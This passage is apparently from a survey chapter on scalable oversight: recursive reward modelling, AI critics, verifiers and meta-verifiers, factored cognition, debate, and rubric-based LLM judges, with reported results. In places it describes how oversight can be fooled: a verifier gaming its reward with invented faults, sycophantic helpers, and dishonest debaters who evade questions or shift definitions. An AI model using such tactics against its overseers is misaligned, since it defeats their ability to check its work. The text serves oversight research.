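Each agent in the series learns from evaluations that earlier agents helped to make. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers evaluate only their direct reports, with help from other teams. Such a company can complete projects that no single employee could evaluate, if everyone is very competent.

In recursive reward modelling, the number of judgements that must be right can grow quickly with each level. Suppose the user's unaided evaluations at the first level are right 99 per cent of the time, and each helper is as reliable as the evaluations that trained it. At every later level, the user consults four helpers, needs all four to be right, and makes a mistake of their own 1 per cent of the time. A second-level evaluation then depends on five correct judgements, one from each helper and one from the user. A third-level evaluation depends on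 21, because each of the four helpers depends on five and the user must also be right, and a fourth-level evaluation depends on 85.

| Level | Judgements that must all be right | Accuracy, one helper per job | Accuracy, majority of three helpers per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 95.1% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 21 | 81.0% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 85 | 42.6% | 98.8% |

Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first, shown in the last column, is to use several agents for the same job. If three helpers make independent errors and the user goes with the majority, a 1 per cent error rate for each becomes about 0.03 per cent for the group. Errors then stop growing from level to level. The second is to train agents to look for mistakes and counteract them.

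Leike and colleagues leave open whether either remedy would work. They argue that if the error stays bounded, one can prove by induction that every agent in the series is aligned (behaves as the user intends), because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another. But as with repeated debates, a majority vote does not protect against shared errors, and three copies of one model, trained on the same user's verdicts, will share many. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, gives the example of a helper that tells users what they want to hear. Such a helper could lead the user to reward a worse agent at the next level, which then becomes a helper itself.

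### Do AI critics help people find flaws?

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test with summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. Reviewers wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could, and some also saw eight criticisms from a model. A third of the summaries came from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers who saw the model's criticisms found the intended flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who didn't, with a margin of about 5 points on each figure.

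Reviewers with help found more to criticise without becoming noticeably less accurate. To check whether the help had persuaded reviewers to make false criticisms, the people who wrote the misleading summaries assessed the criticisms, and judged 71 per cent valid with help and 73 per cent without. On summaries written by a model, reviewers found fault with 78 per cent with help and 54 per cent without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had help.

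It is harder to say whether the lower ratings were better, because a summary has no agreed correct score. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading criticism of a good summary may look the same as a good criticism of a poor one. The task was also fairly easy, since reviewers needed ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues did not take the recursive step of training a better summariser on the assisted ratings.

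They also tested whether a model fails to mention flaws it can detect. Models chose the better of two answers in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, it criticised both answers and people judged how serious the criticisms were. For summaries, using the model's estimates led to better choices than using its criticisms, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. This suggests that the models detected some signs of flaws that their criticisms left out, though these signs may have been superficial, such as a careless writer's style. For addition problems and reading comprehension, using the criticisms led to better choices.

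In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested a critic on computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug and tried to make sure that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train a new critic, CriticGPT.

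When code contained ChatGPT's own errors, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. However, CriticGPT reported far more nonexistent bugs than they did, and a larger number of trivial complaints. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, and their reviews were about as thorough.

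McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time. Part of the difference arises because the critic had picked out the answers in the first group, whereas the second group covered supposedly flawless answers in general. Picking out suspicious answers is still useful if people have time to recheck only a few.

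When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on code without inserted bugs, the critics did much worse, probably because reviewers agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to compare it with. Reviewers also saw a description of the known bug when they compared critiques in the final tests. A user of recursive reward modelling would not have that description. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they do not know when a second step would be worth adding.

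### Checking the critic

DeepSeek's model DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a second step. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 0, ½ or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a bad proof 0, even if the faults it listed did not exist.

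To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues also had mathematicians score the verifier's reports, and used these scores to train a "meta-verifier". It checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the verifier's score. The new reward multiplies the old one by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by invented faults can now earn nothing. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement after the verifier had been trained to increase its ratings, so the rise is weak evidence that mathematicians would have thought the reports were better.

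The model that writes the proofs was also trained to assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If a proof is worthless, the model receives up to 0.24 for rating it worthless and nothing for rating it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs correct when it wrote and assessed them in a single response, even where the separate verifier easily found flaws.

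In the last two rounds of training, AI systems replaced the human markers entirely. The verifier analysed each new proof many times. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked that analysis several times, and a majority vote decided whether to confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no reported fault survived the checks, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a proof could also count as correct because the verifier was unable to find its faults.

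The best evidence for the method comes from mathematicians who marked the finished model's proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. In both contests it wrote and revised many proofs per problem, and stopped early only when a proof passed all 64 of its own checks. The proofs the mathematicians accepted in full had passed all 64. This shows that AI checks can replace much of the human marking during training, at least where experts can agree on whether a proof is valid.

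*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar reward and accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. This method scored 82.1, well above a version of GPT-5.5, on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Requiring all eight checks to accept improves soundness but reduces completeness. Suppose each check has a 40 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a good one. If the checks err independently, the eight together accept fewer than 2 per cent of bad proofs but also reject about a third of good ones.

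A critique's correctness is harder to define outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses critiques written by people, and rewards a model more when its own critique makes the same points. Two fairly small models learned to judge answers better this way than by training on verdicts alone. Since human critiques are expensive, *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from them and applies these to examples that have only a verdict. It reports improvements on seven benchmarks, but another AI model, GPT-5.5, judged the quality of the critiques.

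Another possibility is to reward a critic when its critique leads to a better answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this makes critiques more helpful for revision but leaves the critic poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that training can collapse. It therefore trains the critic to judge whether answers are correct first. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from a weaker model to train a stronger one. Some of these critiques are misleading, so it keeps only those that are relevant and lead the stronger model to a correct revised answer. This filter works only on questions whose answers are already known, for which a user has little need of a critic.

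### Critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the first level, people answered a question themselves. At the second, they saw two other people's answers, with the reasoning behind them, and gave their own verdict. At the third, they also saw two such verdicts. Accuracy rose at each level. In school mathematics it went from 66 to 83 to 91 per cent, with little change in the time each person took.

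People at the higher levels benefit from more work by others, so Wen and colleagues also compared each level with a majority vote that took the same total effort. Most of the advantage disappeared in this comparison. In five subjects with 64 questions each, judging critiques scored 0 to 4 percentage points higher than a vote among ordinary critiques, a difference of fewer than three questions per subject.

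In a later experiment, people judged the work of AI models on harder questions, which the models answered better than the people did. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, and the people gave the final verdict at each level.

| Test and model | AI's own answers | People alone | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
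|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People gained the most from seeing the AI's answers. They could have got much of that gain by copying the AI, but they also scored between 1.6 and 7 points higher than the AI's own answers. Seeing critiques as well helped in three of the four cases. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four, so these results don't support adding levels indefinitely.

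Models that judged their own answers and critiques mostly gained little at any level of critique. Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 55.5 per cent of the time when one of the two answers it saw was right, but only 1.1 per cent of the time when both were wrong. With both answers wrong, it did hardly any better at the next two levels. These models are weak by 2026 standards, and DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that training can improve a critic a good deal. But the models tested here behaved much like the helpers with shared errors in the calculation above, in that further levels of critique almost never corrected the result once both answers were wrong.

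## Can hard claims be broken into parts a person can check?

Debate and recursive reward modelling both depend on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people or AI systems can do hard thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks, each done with little knowledge of the others. The research organisation Ought tested this idea on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Ought says the aim of dividing the work is to make each piece easier to check and automate.

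For the hypothesis to help a judge, a hard claim must break down into parts the judge can check, an AI system must be able to find those parts, and the judge must be able to see that the parts, if true, establish the whole claim. Any of these conditions can fail without the others failing. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from steps that a mathematician can check one at a time, but finding them took over 350 years. For a claim such as "these two companies should merge", an AI system can easily list true facts about costs, customers and staff, but the judge may check every one and still not know whether together they justify a merger.

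In a reply to Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah states a strong and a weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or split it into sub-questions and combine the answers correctly. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree of sub-questions and sub-answers that supports that answer, and a person can check each leaf of the tree and each step from sub-answers to answer. The weak version also requires that the person never accept a wrong answer on the basis of correct sub-answers.

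Amplification needs the strong version, because a person does the splitting during training. Debate needs only the weak version if the debaters are capable enough to find the tree, so it requires less of the person and more of the AI. Recursive reward modelling is somewhere in between, since an agent may propose how to split up an evaluation but the user still combines the reports.

The main reason to believe either version is that much difficult work is already divided into smaller parts. Referees check long proofs line by line, and a carmaker can buy steel without knowing how to make it. Even a person who spends a month on one problem works in short stretches, with only a few ideas in mind at a time, and recovers the rest from memory and notes. If notes could record everything that person remembers, thirty people could each do one day of the work instead.

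The same organisation also tested this directly with relay programming, in which one programmer works on a puzzle for ten minutes, then leaves the code and some notes for the next, who starts fresh. The puzzles are like those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. In one, the task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. Some puzzles have obvious pieces. In one about primes, the programmers saw that they needed a fast primality test, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. The cube puzzle is harder to divide because the main difficulty is thinking of a method, and a half-formed idea is hard to explain in a note.

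A relay that gets stuck doesn't necessarily show that the puzzle can't be broken into useful parts, since ten minutes may be too short or the notes may have been poor. Relays also test whether people can produce an answer in parts, whereas a judge only has to check an answer.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In Ought's later study, participants checked a claim about a Roger Ebert film review they had not read. An expert who had read the review wrote the claim, such as "the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The claim was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported it with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, attacked each step with further quotations. Each participant saw a single step and estimated either how likely the claim was if the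 sub-claims were true, or how likely a sub-claim was given the quotations for and against it.

The aggregator was "all must hold", so a claim passed only if every step passed. At least four people judged each step, with an average of more than seven. The researchers had to choose how to combine these people's judgements, for instance by taking the median or a low percentile, and how high the result had to be for the step to pass. They compared three versions of each tree: the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the claim with sub-claims and quotations.

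| What the participants saw | Overall accuracy | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 55% | 0 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| Claim and quotations | 65% | 2 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
| Claim, sub-claims and quotations | 69% | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 |

Ought chose the settings behind these figures after the fact, separately for each version, so that over 80 per cent of accepted claims would be true. This inflated the results. Participants who saw only the claim knew nothing about the review and guessed correctly on just 20 of 51 claims, yet the fitted settings still produced the 55 per cent in the first row. We also can't tell whether sub-claims helped, because the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Participants disagreed widely about the same step. With more ordinary settings (the 25th percentile of the estimates and a pass mark of 50 per cent), the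 method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, out of 49 claims in total.

Ought examined each of these 21 mistakes. When participants accepted a false claim, it was usually because they overlooked missing evidence or because a single step was still complicated. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The participants found this convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Each sub-claim was close to the truth, and the mistake was in inferring the full claim from them.

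The second expert had no good way to point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and quoting the review can't show that an argument about it leaves something out. Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" but meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had finished college, but no single 200-character quotation did. A critic allowed to explain the flaw in their own words might have caught both claims. Ought proposed allowing this but had not tried it.

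Ought hopes to move on to trees of depth 5, which could support claims about whole collections of books. If every step has to pass, judges must be far more reliable for trees of this size, because a true claim fails if they mistakenly reject even one step. A debate avoids most of this risk because the judge checks only one path.

### Knowledge that does not come in steps

Half of the true claims that failed in Ought's study failed because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing a film's avant-garde scenes without ever calling it avant-garde. In another review, a paragraph describes how a woman puts up with a racist at work, a driver who fills the road with smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The reviewer doesn't say in any one sentence that the film is good, but a reader of the whole paragraph can tell that the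 reviewer likes it. Ought expects larger trees to handle such cases.

Larger trees may help when someone can say what each sentence contributes. They are less likely to help with tacit knowledge, which a person gains from many examples but cannot spell out. A radiologist who has read 100,000 scans might say that a shadow looks malignant and, when asked why, mention its irregular edge. But she has judged hundreds of shadows with similar edges benign. She is relying on a resemblance to past cases she could not list. A judge who checks the irregular edge is checking an argument she made up afterwards, and may reject a correct diagnosis because that argument is weak. AI systems learn from far more examples than any radiologist sees, so much of what they know may also be tacit.

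If the judge cannot check why the shadow looks malignant, one option is to check how often the radiologist is right instead. If she called 200 shadows malignant last year, the hospital's records show how many turned out to be malignant on biopsy. Two debaters who disagree about the total can narrow their dispute to one patient, as they would when counting primes. This works for judgements that are made often and whose outcomes become known. It helps little with a forecast of a new pension law's effects over thirty years, because there is no record to count.

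Splitting can also lose information that somebody could have stated. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI had a model summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People who gave feedback on a higher-level summary could compare it with the summaries it was made from instead of reading the book.

But each level of summary can draw only on what the level below kept. Suppose a locked drawer appears in chapter 2 of a novel, and in chapter 30 it turns out to hold the will that settles the plot. Someone summarising chapter 2 alone has no reason to include the drawer. The final summary then includes the discovery of the will, but a person working from the summaries cannot tell whether the author prepared for it. Each summary may be faithful to the text directly beneath it, so a judge who compares them level by level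 finds no mistake. Debate has an advantage here, because a debater who has read the whole book could point to the sentence about the drawer in chapter 2.

### The record of organisations

Companies and laboratories already divide hard problems among people who each see only a part. Sceptics use these organisations' record to judge what a tree of AI systems could do, especially if each system imitates a person. Doubling the staff seldom doubles the work done. Someone has to decide who does what, and when a project fails, it can be very hard to work out whose part caused the failure.

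In large trees, messages that people like to pass on are also more likely to reach the top, even if everybody means well. Suppose a person near the bottom is asked about shipping costs and replies that whoever asked the top question urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, each person above forwards it, whether or not it is true. In a tree with a million leaves, a message that only one person in ten thousand would write appears about a hundred times, and the versions people are most willing to forward reach the top.

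A general method of supervision would also have to split almost every problem into parts a person can check. Markets and production lines show only that some problems divide well. If a problem has even one necessary part that nobody can divide or check, the whole problem can't be verified this way.

Companies have trouble partly because people's interests conflict, and copies of one AI system might not have conflicting interests. Economic theories of why firms are organised as they are rely heavily on these conflicts. But small teams that share a goal also have trouble, because it takes work to find out how much a request would burden a colleague. Cheap labour is perhaps a more important difference. A tree of AI systems could spend 99 per cent of its effort on coordination and on checking its own answers, while a firm that did the same would go bankrupt. Somebody would still have to design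 that coordination, which could be as hard as the original problem.

The record of organisations is stronger evidence against amplification than against debate. Amplification builds its answer from the tree of subquestions, so every level has to pass on what matters. In a debate, an AI system finds the answer however it can, and the tree only has to exist as a way to defend that answer.

### Does debate need the hypothesis at all?

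Demski thinks debate may work on a different assumption. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that there are no "indescribable hellworlds", meaning that if an option is terrible by a person's own values, someone could explain to that person why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. Training an AI system to produce defeaters is not enough, because it would learn to argue convincingly against anything. He therefore assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too.

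In Demski's version of the game, one system makes a proposal and the two systems then take turns replying. After each turn, there is some chance that the debate ends. The judge rates each statement when it is made, assuming that nobody will refute it. A system gains 1 point for a convincing defeater, and its opponent loses 2. In his example, someone has found $100, and the first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are watching their diets, and the second concedes.

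The uneven scoring is meant to make conceding worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the debate ends after a given turn. A debater who has just lost the argument could put forward a false defeater, which earns 1 point now but which an honest opponent will refute if the debate continues. If the penalty for being refuted were only 1 point, the false defeater would earn 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* points on average, which is always a gain. With a 2-point penalty, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is a loss whenever *p* is below one half.

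Demski's game doesn't require the case for an answer to split into parts that add up to a proof. The judge considers each statement on its merits, and later turns protect the judge from being fooled by earlier ones. Demski imagines a judge who approves any travel route that an AI system calls "peaceful" without checking its length, but who sees the mistake once somebody explains it. In return, the guarantee is weaker, and the game corresponds to NP because the judge has to assess the first answer directly. Demski suggests that the judge could open further debates to help with this.

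Shah's main objection is that honest statements may also have replies that convince the judge. If every statement has such a reply, honest and dishonest debaters are in the same position, and no scoring rule can favour the honest one. Demski's rule could then make matters worse, because the first debater could lie and the second could concede at once for fear of losing 2 points if an honest refutation were itself refuted.

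Demski conceded that his scoring rule has an advantage only under rather odd assumptions, and that debate looks bound to fail under those assumptions anyway. Shah had argued that Demski's premises imply the weak version of factored cognition, but conceded that they don't seem to. Shah's tree contained leaves of the form "nobody has a defeater for this", which a person can take on trust if the debaters play perfectly but cannot check.

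Debate probably doesn't need a complete tree, then, but it still needs someone who can explain a flaw and a judge who can recognise it once explained. Tacit knowledge is a problem for this version too, because a radiologist who feels that a colleague's diagnosis is wrong but can't say why has no defeater to offer.

### Training an AI system to find the parts

Debate relies on capable debaters, which raises the practical question of how an AI system would learn to split problems well. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents that divide a task and hand the parts to copies of themselves, which may divide those parts again. In their text-based games, a program can check whether the whole task succeeded, but there is no answer key for the subtasks because the agent invents them as it goes.

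Before an agent hands a subtask to a copy of itself, it writes a short list of weighted criteria for success, which it cannot change later. When the copy finishes, the same model scores the result against the list. The agent also earns a reward for how it divides the work, but only if the whole task succeeds. The reward for each handover is the fraction of the leaves in the tree of subtasks that lie beneath it. In a tree with twelve leaves, the agent earns 0.5 for a handover with six leaves beneath it.

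Agents trained this way beat earlier recursive agents by an average of 5 points on one set of games and 13 on the other. The reward for dividing the work helped when subtasks depended on one another but made little difference when they were nearly independent.

But the method relies on outcomes that a computer or another judge can verify. Untrained agents wrote criteria that had little to do with success. To correct this, Lyu and colleagues ran the same subtask several times and rewarded the agent when its criteria ranked the verified successes above the failures. The reward for dividing the work also depends on knowing that the whole task succeeded. In a debate about an unread pull request or a merger, the overall outcome can't be checked this way, so these results show that agents can learn to split tasks with checkable outcomes, which are the tasks where supervisors least need the help.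 The reward also gives every leaf equal weight, so a handover that leads to six trivial leaves gets a larger reward than one that leads to the only hard leaf.

### When the judge is a language model

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, often with a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. A rubric splits "is this a good answer?" into smaller questions, much as evaluating a novel can be split into judging its plot, grammar and prose. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, report large gains from splitting the questions recursively.

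The method begins with a model that reads a task and eight sample answers, then proposes yes-or-no criteria. If more than two samples meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate good answers from better ones, so the model splits it into finer criteria. One filter drops any criterion that favours the answers of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those of a stronger one, GPT-4o. A second filter drops criteria that overlap with existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average number of criteria has grown from 7.4 to about 20. To compare two answers, the judge marks each on every criterion and prefers the one with the higher weighted total.

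The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the better answer. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and PPE has about 10,200 pairs that people had compared.

| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
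| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursively split and filtered | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| The same, with adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

In the main result, GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench rises from 55.6 to 73.3 per cent, but recursion can account for only a small part of the gain. Criteria written after seeing sample answers add 11.2 of the 17.7 points without any recursion. Splitting and filtering the criteria add another 3.2 points, or about 11 pairs out of 350, and better weights add the remaining 3.3. Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the criteria may give GPT-4o knowledge it lacked.

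The PPE results are better evidence for the method. Sample answers alone made GPT-4o slightly worse there, while splitting and filtering raised its score by 6.5 points on a much larger set. But the filter gives the system information about which of two models usually gives better answers, which a judge without a rubric doesn't have. The second row shows a general risk of decomposition. Splitting a judgement into plausible criteria that no one had tested against real answers made both judges much worse than using no rubric, and worse than chance on JudgeBench.

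The adjusted weights address the problem of correlated evidence. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on the judge's error rate, exp(−Ξ/2), with

Ξ = (*w*ᵀμ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

where *w* holds the weights of the criteria, μ how strongly each one points to the better answer, and Σ how far their errors vary together. In the simplest case, *m* criteria are equally informative, have equal weights, and any two have errors with correlation *r*. They are then worth as much as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are worth 2.5 independent ones and twenty are worth 3.0, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. Finer splitting soon stops helping if the new criteria repeat the errors of the old ones.

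### Splitting with the prompt held constant

A judge told to split an answer into claims usually gets a longer and more careful prompt than a judge told just to give a verdict, so if it does better, the extra instructions may be the reason. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges whose prompts were about equally detailed. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Some judges had to list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference. Others had to list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covered them, and some had to do both. A holistic judge was given a rubric with four points and told not to split anything.

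The questions came from TruthfulQA, ASQA and QAMPARI. The wrong candidates on TruthfulQA were common misconceptions. The incomplete candidates on ASQA and QAMPARI contained half of the reference's answers and no errors. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Question set | Splits the candidate | Holistic rubric | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
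| TruthfulQA | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| ASQA | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| QAMPARI | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims, the usual method, did worse than the holistic rubric on ASQA for all four models tested, by between 7 and 16 points, and used more text. A list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 per cent of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, but 87 per cent when it split the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the judge has to notice a contradiction, splitting the candidate did at least as well as the holistic rubric. These results match Ought's experience with people, who also overlooked missing evidence when they went through an argument piece by piece.

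The holistic rubric mentioned completeness but the main prompt for splitting the candidate did not, so Zhang also tried a splitting prompt that did. On a smaller ASQA sample, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78 per cent with this prompt, compared with 88 to 94 per cent for three wordings of the holistic rubric. Output format also mattered, as a holistic judge dropped from 88 to 80 per cent when it had to fill in lists of supported and unsupported claims.

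All of Zhang's judges worked in a single call to the model, so the study does not test checking each part in a separate call. Two other papers give some reason to expect separate calls to help. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a model's verdict on one criterion for the same answer shifts with the other criteria it is judging at the time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) finds that batching judgements saves calls but generally makes the judgements worse.

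Even so, separate calls would not make the leaves reliable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models on single rubric items for research reports and coding tasks and found substantial noise in their verdicts. Majority voting consistently helped, but each extra vote helped less.

### Whose standard does the judge apply?

A judge's score also depends on who decided which verdicts were right. Zhang relabelled 60 of the candidates by hand. One ASQA candidate gave 6 December 1865 as the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US constitution, but the reference also included the date when Congress passed it. The answer was originally labelled incomplete, and Zhang labelled it supported. Zhang changed only nine labels, all in cases like this one, but the changes reversed the order of the methods. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and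 the original labels, splitting the reference gave 56 correct verdicts, the holistic rubric 50 and splitting the candidate 49. Under the new labels, splitting the reference gave 51, the holistic rubric 53 and splitting the candidate 54. One person's labels for 60 answers are weak evidence of which method most people would prefer, but they show that a method can easily score best because it happens to match the labellers' idea of a good answer.

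Information from the labels can also get into the rubric. In one experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model rewrites a judge's checklist of seven questions after seeing the judge's answers and verdicts, along with labels showing which reports should pass. The judge failed one report that should have passed, after answering "yes" to only five of the questions. It correctly failed others with three "yes" answers. From such cases the model can work out how many shortcomings a report can have and still be labelled a pass. A judge using the new checklist will agree with the labels more often, and if it is compared with a judge that never had access to labels, the improvement will look like a benefit of splitting the judgement into seven questions.

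*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) removed this advantage by having an editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify the guidelines that human raters had used, without seeing their ratings. Five language-model judges then agreed with one another more often, but they agreed with the human raters no more than before.

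## What if neither debater can find the false sub-claim?

Even when a claim splits into parts that a judge can check, the judge depends on a debater to point out the false one. Barnes and colleagues tested whether human debaters can do this in their 2019 experiments at OpenAI. Two people who understood the physics debated a question from the book *Thinking Physics*, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. A third person, who knew much less physics, had to pick the right answer. The researchers wanted judges to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

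The researchers chose questions that attentive people often get wrong but that an expert can answer and explain. In one, the judge has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos show clearly what a slinky does, but none of their debaters could find a convincing explanation.

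The researchers mostly tested the rules on themselves, fixed whatever went wrong and tried again, which was quicker than collecting statistics. So their evidence is mainly tactics they saw work, and it doesn't show how often those tactics work.

### Evasion and shifting definitions

In the early debates, debaters could write whatever they liked in turns of up to 350 characters, and the dishonest ones did well by being evasive. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "the density varying" meant and asked a new question instead. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered.

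A more careful judge might not do much better. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gives the example of listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The listener can't tell which mistake to ask about, but the physicists know which one is real.

The researchers therefore let the debaters narrow the dispute themselves. Each debater supported their position with two to four short claims, and the opponent could object to any of them. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a later version in which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this a few times, reach it and win, while a dishonest debater who faces a correct argument will never reach a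 mistake, however many times they do this. Without the deduction, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never end.

Narrowing the dispute made another tactic more effective. With only 250 characters for an argument, debaters could not define their terms precisely, which dishonest debaters exploited. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the total displacement doesn't change, so nothing spills. The dishonest debater changed the meaning to suit the objection, using the ice alone if the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, and the ice together with the air if the honest debater denied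 that water would spill.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but a large argument has far too many. Cross-examination, an idea that came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, commits debaters to what they mean without a written list.

In a debate between AI systems, the researchers save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant. The copy has seen nothing that came after the statement, so it cannot adapt its answer to the attack. The opponent may ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. This questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up none of the judge's time.

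In the iceberg example, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says the word means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilt water. If the copy says the word means both, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copy gives different answers at different times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

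The same tactic can arise in a debate about counting. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong because the only prime left is 7. Once a copy has said whether "between" includes 5, the honest debater knows whether to challenge the addition or the second count.

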